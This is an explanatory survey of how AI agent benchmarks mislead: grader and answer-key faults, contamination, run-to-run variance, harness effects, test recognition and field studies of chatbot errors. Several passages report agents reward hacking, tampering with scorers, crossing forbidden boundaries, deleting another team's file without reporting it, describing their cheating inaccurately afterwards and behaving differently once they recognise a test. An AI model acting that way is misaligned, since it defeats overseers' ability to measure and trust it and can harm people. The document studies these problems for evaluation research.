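A benchmark can have a defect that doesn't affect its published scores. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a tool's description says it adds mobile data only to active phone lines, but the code also adds it to suspended ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 action sequences that use this defect, and the grader passed the defective tool and failed a repaired one every time. However, none of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the defect, so it may never have changed a real agent's grade.

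The automatic checker in this study also missed most of the defects the researchers planted to test it, so a clean result from such a tool is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### What has been repaired

Several of these benchmarks now have corrected versions. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, audited and patched its simulated customers for τ²-bench. Another release in March 2026 added corrected task sets, and the original τ-bench is now labeled outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

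*WebArena Verified* reviews all 812 WebArena tasks and replaces the loose text matching. It also removes the LLM judge, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*. The new graders reduced wrongful failures by about 11% on one agent, which shows that the old graders had rejected correct work as well as accepting incorrect work.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test whose grader counted an attack as successful if a command appeared in a log. That fault alone had overstated performance by 32.5 points. The fixes to Terminal-Bench became version 2.1. SWE-bench Verified is still in use, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" and gives results on only 484 of its tasks.

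A repair helps only those who use the repaired version, so a score without a version number is hard to interpret.

### Automating the audit

Six engineers for each of 138 tasks comes to more than 800 reviews, and few benchmark designers can pay for that many. Automated audits use language models for much of the reading. *AgentSuite* introduces one called COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). It is based on the premise that many faults are mismatches between four parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. COBA compares these parts using fixed rules and review by a language model. For the shop's late-refund task, it would compare the refund in the answer key with the policy the agent has to follow, and flag the contradiction. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA's findings closely match those of expert reviewers and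 include problems that people tend to miss.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a similar system, BenchGuard, which reads a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and can also use agents' traces as evidence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that converts every benchmark to a common format, which let its developers audit 168 benchmarks with the same prompts and rubrics.

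Automated audits have the same weaknesses as LLM judges. A model that overlooks an ambiguity when taking a test may overlook it again when auditing that test. These audits are most useful for choosing which tasks people should examine, and the share of tasks they flag should not be treated as an error rate until someone has checked a sample of the flagged tasks.

### The case for reading logs

Even a benchmark with a correct answer key and sound tools can mislead if it records only pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation of agents requires log analysis, the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced. A pass-or-fail result can't show that an agent's ability will carry over to real use, or that the agent acted safely during the task.

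Their example comes from 13 of the τ-bench tasks they judged sound, in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but in the logs, customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would see a difference between the models that the overall score doesn't reflect.

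Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They are answering the objection that designers should simply build better benchmarks, which they accept in principle. SWE-bench Verified supports their argument, since many faults remained after three expert reviews of each task.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a shortcut that works in the test may fail after a small change to the software. This is their answer to another possible objection, that an agent which succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. The objection is even weaker for transparency, because the final state of a database can't show whether the shop's agent really opened the policy page.

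The most serious objection to analysing logs is that long logs need LLM judges, whose errors must then be evaluated too, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. The first claim is plausible, although judges do badly when the log they receive leaves out the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to confirm that the log is complete and to check the judge against human labels on examples not used to write its instructions. The second claim is an estimate, and they don't test it by comparing what evaluators would learn from spending the same budget on each approach.

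The evidence an evaluator needs also depends on the question. A handful of confirmed cases is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's data, and the main danger is missing them. An evaluator who claims that some behaviour makes an agent fail needs accurate labels on passes as well as failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore makes defining the purpose of the analysis the first step, and gives the example of using logs to check whether a run of Cybench had worked as intended.

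### Passing by cheating

Reward hacking means satisfying a scoring rule without doing the job properly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published agents' reward hacking rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

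A grader that measured only free space would pass that run. Suppose two agents have the same outcome score, each passing 80% of a set of tasks, but the first cheats at the lowest of Gray Swan's rates and the second at the highest. The first must have passed at least 79% of its runs without cheating. The second can have passed at most 37% of its runs without cheating, because it cheated in all the others.

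Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, ran the models and published the results, so the test is independent of the models' developers. But it keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't check the scenarios for the kinds of fault auditors have found in other benchmarks. Small differences between scores also depend on the choice of scenarios. Each scenario contributes four points to the average, so Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheated in every run of two scenarios, or occasionally in many. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide for one or two odd scenarios to explain, but these scores don't show how often either model would cheat on a shop's ordinary work.

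Asking an agent whether it cheated is less reliable than reading its log. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to search full traces for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. It treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. All five models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

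### Contamination in training and during search

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a test's questions or answers. If this happens during training, the model may reproduce a memorized solution instead of generating a new one. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its bugs and their fixes come from popular public software.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered which software release had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. A judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

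This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how much exposure raised the scores. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 passed all of them from memory, they added about six points to its score. Memory may also have helped on tasks that were possible without it, which would make the total larger.

An agent with a search tool can find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found solutions to security challenges in blogs, and browsing agents that opened the benchmark's dataset on a public website.

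BrowseComp is vulnerable to leaked answers because its questions require long searches. Suppose an agent can answer 50% of the questions without leaks and finds leaked answers to 4%. If the leaks are spread evenly, half of them are for questions it would have answered correctly anyway, so its score rises to 52%. But an agent searches longest when it is stuck, so it is more likely to find leaks for questions it would otherwise have failed, and its score could reach 54%. An agent that makes more searches also gains more from leaks, which can make a persistent agent look more skilful than it is.

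A leaked answer is usually true, and the page it came from may well support it. Contamination therefore breaks task validity without making the agent's statements less factual. An agent could even be fully transparent about it by reporting that it found the answer in a copy of the test, but a grader that compares only the final answer would miss that report.

Keeping the questions private is the most direct remedy. OpenAI points to its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Zhu, Jin and colleagues could examine the ten benchmarks in their study only because the code was open. One compromise, used for AA-Omniscience, is to publish some questions and withhold the rest, which lets outsiders inspect a sample.

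A frozen collection of web pages keeps out leaked answers and prevents the kind of decay that broke OSWorld's Chrome tasks. But someone has to assemble and store the collection, and it resembles the live web less every month. An agent may also lose marks because the page it needed was never saved.

Designers can also replace old questions with new ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor after finding that contamination in it was much rarer and milder. New questions need the same costly review as the old ones, and some will have faults of their own. Because earlier results came from different questions, a buyer can compare last year's agent with this year's only if someone runs both on the same version.

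## Repeating a test and changing its conditions

Even when two agents run on the same version of a benchmark, one may score higher by chance. An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, with the same prompt, tools and grader.

### How far one run can mislead

Most papers on agents report a score from a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested this practice with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. At that standard deviation, two identical agents would differ by two points or more about a third of the time, so a reported two-point gain is very weak evidence of progress when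 each agent was run only once.

When a test is repeated, results on individual tasks vary much more than the average score. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same mid-range model on a coding benchmark. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only in some runs.

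*SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that on an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. Which model appears better therefore depends on whether one looks at the first run or the third.

Luck also distorts any list of tasks that an agent has "solved". In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tasks with a recorded success tended to score lower when the researchers repeated them, and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher. The average changed by at most 0.03 because the two effects offset each other.

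### At least once, or every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. **pass@k** is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and **pass^k** is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each run of a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%.

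*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) links pass@k to whether a task can succeed with retries, and pass^k to whether success is reproducible. Pass@8 matters to a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works. A customer who asks a shop's agent about returns gets only one answer and can't tell whether it is correct. If eight customers ask the same question, pass^8 is the chance that the agent answers all of them correctly.

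The 43% assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. Real tasks differ. A policy page with a layout that the agent can't read will defeat it every time, and so will a question with a wrong answer key. Two invented agents show how much this matters:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent B always passes 90 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

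A single run of each task can't show whether an agent passes the same tasks every time or has the same chance of passing any task. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In one set of repeated runs in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the agent passed 19.3% of individual runs. If every run had an independent 19.3% chance of passing, the agent would have passed all five runs on about 3 tasks in 10,000, but it did so on 13.8% of tasks. Its passes were therefore heavily concentrated in certain tasks, though not completely. Of the 24 tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

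An evaluator must therefore estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the headline score to the power *k* would treat every agent like Agent A. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the usual estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%. Estimating pass^8 from five runs would require further assumptions.

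Agent B is easier to work with because once the shop has found the ten tasks, it can send them to a person. But the score still depends on what the grader checks. Suppose an agent answers "You have 30 days, I checked the policy page" in all eight runs but opened the page in only five. If the grader checks only the 30-day answer, the agent gets a perfect pass^8, even though it falsely claimed to have checked the page in three runs.

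### Princeton's reliability measures

The largest study of repeated agent runs under changed conditions comes from the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures, borrowing ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These are the main ones for factuality and transparency:

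| Measure | What the researchers did | How they computed the score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Ran each task five times | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the task's success rate |
| Robustness | Made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, or reworded the request | Accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| Calibration | Asked the agent, after each task, how confident it was | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
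| Discrimination | Used the same confidence ratings | Chance that a random success has a higher rating than a random failure |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an earlier audit.

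Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, so agents often failed tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order.

Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in another format. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. That is an awkward weakness for a shop, since one customer will ask to "send back" the headphones and another to "get a refund". (These rewordings kept the meaning the same, unlike the requests that pressed agents to hide a failure.)

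A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if an agent passes it in all five runs or fails it in all five. One failure in five runs lowers the score to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. A weak agent can therefore become less consistent as it improves, if it starts to pass some runs of tasks it always failed before. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, but consistent failure by small models may also contribute.

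The gap between accuracy and reliability is also partly due to how reliability is scored. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the top on two of the three kinds of robustness, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. This doesn't explain the low consistency, which is the stronger evidence that agents remain unreliable.

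Two features of the experiment limit comparisons between models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. This difference could make newer models look less consistent than older ones. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark.

Reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks.

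### Good calibration, no warning

Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, but discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which tasks it will fail, didn't always improve with it. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

Suppose three research agents each tell the online shop the return periods of ten competitors and rate their confidence in each answer. Each agent gets seven right and three wrong.

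| | Confidence in the seven right figures | Confidence in the three wrong figures | Average calibration gap | Brier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 95% | 95% | 25 points | 0.27 |
| New agent | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Third agent | 90% | 30% | 16 points | 0.03 |

The new agent is perfectly calibrated, since it is 70% confident in each figure and right 70% of the time. The manager learns that about three figures are wrong but not which three, so he has to recheck all ten. The third agent is less well calibrated, because it is underconfident about its correct figures and overconfident about its wrong ones. But it rates every correct figure above every wrong one, so the manager can find all the errors by rechecking the three lowest-rated figures.

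The last column gives the Brier error, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the figure is right, 0 if it is wrong). It penalises both kinds of fault, which is why Rabanser and colleagues use it, subtracted from 1, as their overall score for predictability. A buyer still needs the separate measures, because the old and new agents have similar Brier errors and neither agent's stated confidence separates its right figures from its wrong ones.

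Faults in the benchmark affect these measures too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 audited ones. Calibration was better on the audited tasks for almost every agent, but consistency wasn't reliably better.

The agent gave all these ratings when asked, after it had finished its work. An agent that can rate its own work accurately when asked may still give a customer a wrong figure without expressing any doubt.

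### Humanity's First Exam

GAIA and τ-bench tasks are difficult, so inconsistent results on them may be unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether models are consistent on easy questions. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a question and three close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

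The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four variants correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the corresponding measure that allows retries. The difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 points for the least reliable.

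GPT-6.2 Astra came first. According to Faisal, it answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and had a family pass^4 of 92.4%. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would have completed only about 70% of families without error. Its mistakes were therefore concentrated in a few families, as expected if some questions are consistently harder for it. The margin of error must also account for this clustering. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, so the set is effectively closer to 136 questions than 544.

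The failure rates don't carry over to everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to a person. This method finds weak spots well but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same families repeatedly.

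Errors in visual perception, such as misjudging positions or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. A shop's agent that reads written policies would seldom face those problems. Kelly and colleagues also excluded tools and multi-step tasks so that the scores would reflect the model alone. The exam is good evidence that a model can score well on one attempt and still be unreliable, even on simple questions, but it doesn't measure how reliably an agent looks things up or reports what it did.

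### The same model in another harness

Changing the harness can shift a score much more than repeating the test does. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These figures come from a statement by ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure factuality or transparency, so the example shows only how large the effect can be.

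The standard setup suits comparisons because it gives every model the same conditions. The score from the adapted setup is closer to what a customer would get from a product the developer built around its own model. A buyer who plans to put the model into different software can't rely on either score.

Factuality leaderboards rarely publish results for the same model in different harnesses. The nearest equivalent is probably the EnvTrustBench result in which one model followed false evidence much more often in one harness than in another, but that benchmark doesn't test whether agents' statements are true. A direct test would give one model the same factual questions and the same search engine in two harnesses, and repeat the run several times in each.

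Tests need repeated runs because the harness also affects whether an agent finishes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested whole configurations of model and software on four tasks. On average, 42% of the configurations completed a task in some runs but not in others, with a range of 18% to 72% across tasks. Leaving out the unfinished runs can change the ranking. Suppose one of the shop's agents crashes on the 30 hardest of 100 lookups and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy is 90% on completed runs and 63% on all runs. Another agent that finishes every lookup and gets 80 right would rank lower on completed runs, even though it answers 17 more lookups correctly.

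### Recognising a test

Repeating a test can't correct an error that is the same in every run. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, may cause such an error. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a hundred runs will give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but not in ordinary use. Researchers mainly measure this awareness by asking the model, examining its internal activity, or looking for remarks about testing in its output.

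*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method. It contains 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need or tested the model. Their AUROC for telling test records from real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

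Small choices in the method affected these results. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. If the real records come mostly from one company's models, a model may therefore seem to recognise tests when it is responding to writing style.

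Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how well it recognizes tests, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. A high score doesn't show that the model thinks about testing during an ordinary task, or that it would act differently if it did. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the other two methods on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They first recorded how each model's internal activity differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator. They then used that difference to distinguish real conversations from MASK questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet a separate judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at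 least 93.9% of each model's outputs on MASK questions. The internal signal barely predicted which outputs did contain such signs, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

Counting remarks about testing may therefore miss many cases where a model recognizes that it is being tested. But MASK questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose, so the internal signal could reflect something other than recognition. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also makes the separation look somewhat stronger.

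### Does recognition change the answers?

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused requests more often in responses where they mentioned being tested. The paper describes this link as correlational. An obviously harmful request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion had no effect on the refusal.

To find a cause, researchers have to change what the model is told about the test and keep the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports such an experiment on a task that measures how far models' own values bias their answers. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Bias fell sharply in almost all the models, and the models mentioned testing more often. Among responses to the same kind of prompt, those that mentioned testing also tended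 to be less biased, but this is only a correlation.

The experiment shows that the added sentence caused the change, but it is harder to say that belief in a test did, because "designed to test your behaviour" is also a hint to behave well. Comparing it with a sentence that asks for care without mentioning a test would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also see reassurance in the sentence's large effect, which suggests that hidden recognition of a test wasn't driving the original results. If the models had already recognised the original prompts as a test and adjusted their answers, adding the sentence should have made no difference.

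Bias in answers is related to factuality but distinct from it, and there is less direct evidence on whether recognising a test makes agents more truthful or accurate. The effect probably depends on the benchmark. Recognising that a closed-book question comes from a test doesn't give a model facts it lacks, but it might make the model more likely to guess if it expects the grader to reward guessing. When a model has a search tool, recognising the test can raise its accuracy by helping it cheat. Li and colleagues cite cases in which models exploited their knowledge that a task was an evaluation, including one involving Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. Recognition may affect transparency scores the most, because an agent that can accurately report a failed lookup can also withhold that information.

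Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test may also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. They recommend publishing each benchmark's scores together with a measure of how recognisable the benchmark is.

The shop could check its own agent by running the same failed lookups with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the agent admitted the failure in 95% of the announced runs and 80% of the others, the announcement would have affected its reports, and the lower figure would be the safer guide to ordinary use. If the figure was 95% both times, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be equally candid in tests and ordinary use, or it might have recognised the test without the announcement.

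## Observation of deployed systems

An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test may treat real customers worse than its scores suggest. Researchers therefore also examine products in use. Some question live chatbots, others look for invented references in papers and court filings, and developers sample their own traffic. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that can search the web, which are simple agents. Outsiders rarely see their traces, so field studies reveal more about factuality than about how accurately agents report their actions.

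### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that the British fact-checking charity launched in 2026. Every day for ten weeks, the charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots. They then graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. The five criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The transparency criterion covers whether a chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion, but not whether it ran the searches it mentions.

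The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Suppose a chatbot is asked the same question every day for 70 days and gives last year's benefit rate on 20 of them. A person who asks on a random day has a 29% chance of being misled, which a test on a single day can't show because it records only one right or wrong answer. Asking daily shows how often the answer is wrong, but not why. The model may vary by chance, a web page may have changed, or the company may have updated the product without announcing it. Asking several times on the same day would help, because if answers varied as much within a day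 as between days, chance alone could explain the changes.

Repeating the questions also doesn't widen the range of topics. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports five models, so a complete set would contain 7,700 answers, but they would still cover only 22 questions.

### Thirty-nine errors, but out of how many?

The benchmark grew out of an earlier trial. From February 2026, Full Fact asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutrally worded question about a claim just before publishing its fact check, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

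The charity didn't publish the number of questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Those 39 are entries in the charity's list, 33 from before publication and six from after. An entry can name up to four models, and counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers.

The missing total matters less when comparing models that received the same questions. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. If every model answered every question, Grok was wrong about three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were unusually hard, though, because they concerned claims that professional fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, often pictures or videos with no fact check online yet.

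OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' developer interfaces, which don't reproduce the consumer apps, and OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that its tested models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when chatbots could find the published fact checks. Some models in the trial had also corrected themselves by citing those fact checks. The retest therefore can't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

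Some evidence suggests that the choice of interface matters. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users of the social network X sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. On posts that human fact-checkers had also rated, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok reached through the developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did. The companies are right that the two channels differ, but in this case testing through the developer interface would have overstated how often the bot agrees with fact-checkers.

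NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more favourable results than the charity did in the same month. NPR asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The two results don't conflict, because NPR used text questions about state propaganda that the ratings company NewsGuard had already documented, whereas many of the British questions required a model to identify an image before anyone had published a fact-check.

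### What counts as a failed news answer?

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. They found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger round, which involved 22 public media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

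The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of improvement, because the languages, questions and graders all changed. Journalists are well placed to spot a distorted news story, but they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, so a second set of graders from outside the industry would be useful.

The 45% figure counts answers that failed on accuracy, sourcing, context or separating opinion from fact, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Popular Information reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Of the answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% quoted inaccurately.

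In newer tests, the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions, and almost a quarter of all responses failed a check for political neutrality. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results for elections. Of the answers, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without one. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is narrower and measures how often chatbots repeat a known falsehood.

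| Study | Answers counted | What counts as a failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | Four assistants on 100 news questions | Any significant issue | 51% |
| Broadcasters, 2025 | All answers | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Broadcasters, 2025 | All answers | A serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Answers about elections | Poor accuracy, bias or poor sources | 90% |
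| Forum AI, 2026 | Answers about elections | A factual error | 36% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots on ten false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |

The last figure is also unstable, since a single claim that fooled every chatbot would add ten points to it. An earlier NewsGuard audit found a rate of 35%, up from 18% a year before. The falsehoods come from current news, so a change between rounds may reflect the difficulty of the claims as well as the quality of the chatbots.

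### Invented references in published papers

Answers to test questions don't show how many errors remain in finished work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for one kind of error, references to papers that don't exist. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

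Software first searched two large databases for each cited title and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar found some of those. Some of the rest are real works that the databases lack or the software misread. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

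By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounted for almost two-thirds of the August total, so the problem also affects reviewed work. In most affected papers, only a small share of the references were invented.

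The baseline guards against a mistake that another group made. These researchers had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. When a reader questioned the figure, they rechecked their software and data and corrected the record. In their re-audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), they warn that an audit can report a large effect that its own instrument produced. Subtracting a baseline removes such errors only if they stay constant over time. Zhao and colleagues have supporting evidence that chatbots are behind the rise, since fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

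The 0.39% figure understates how often chatbots invent the references they supply to arXiv authors, because the denominator includes references that people found themselves. About 8% of the chatbots' references were invented if they supplied 5% of all references, and about 2% if they supplied 20%. Authors also delete some invented references before they submit. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that asked models for references directly, the share that was hallucinated ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%.

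Zhao and colleagues found the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. Later checks had left 85.3% of the hallucinated references in place. Their method can't detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't support. Citation benchmarks suggest this fault is common even in agents with search.

### Why court cases cannot give an error rate

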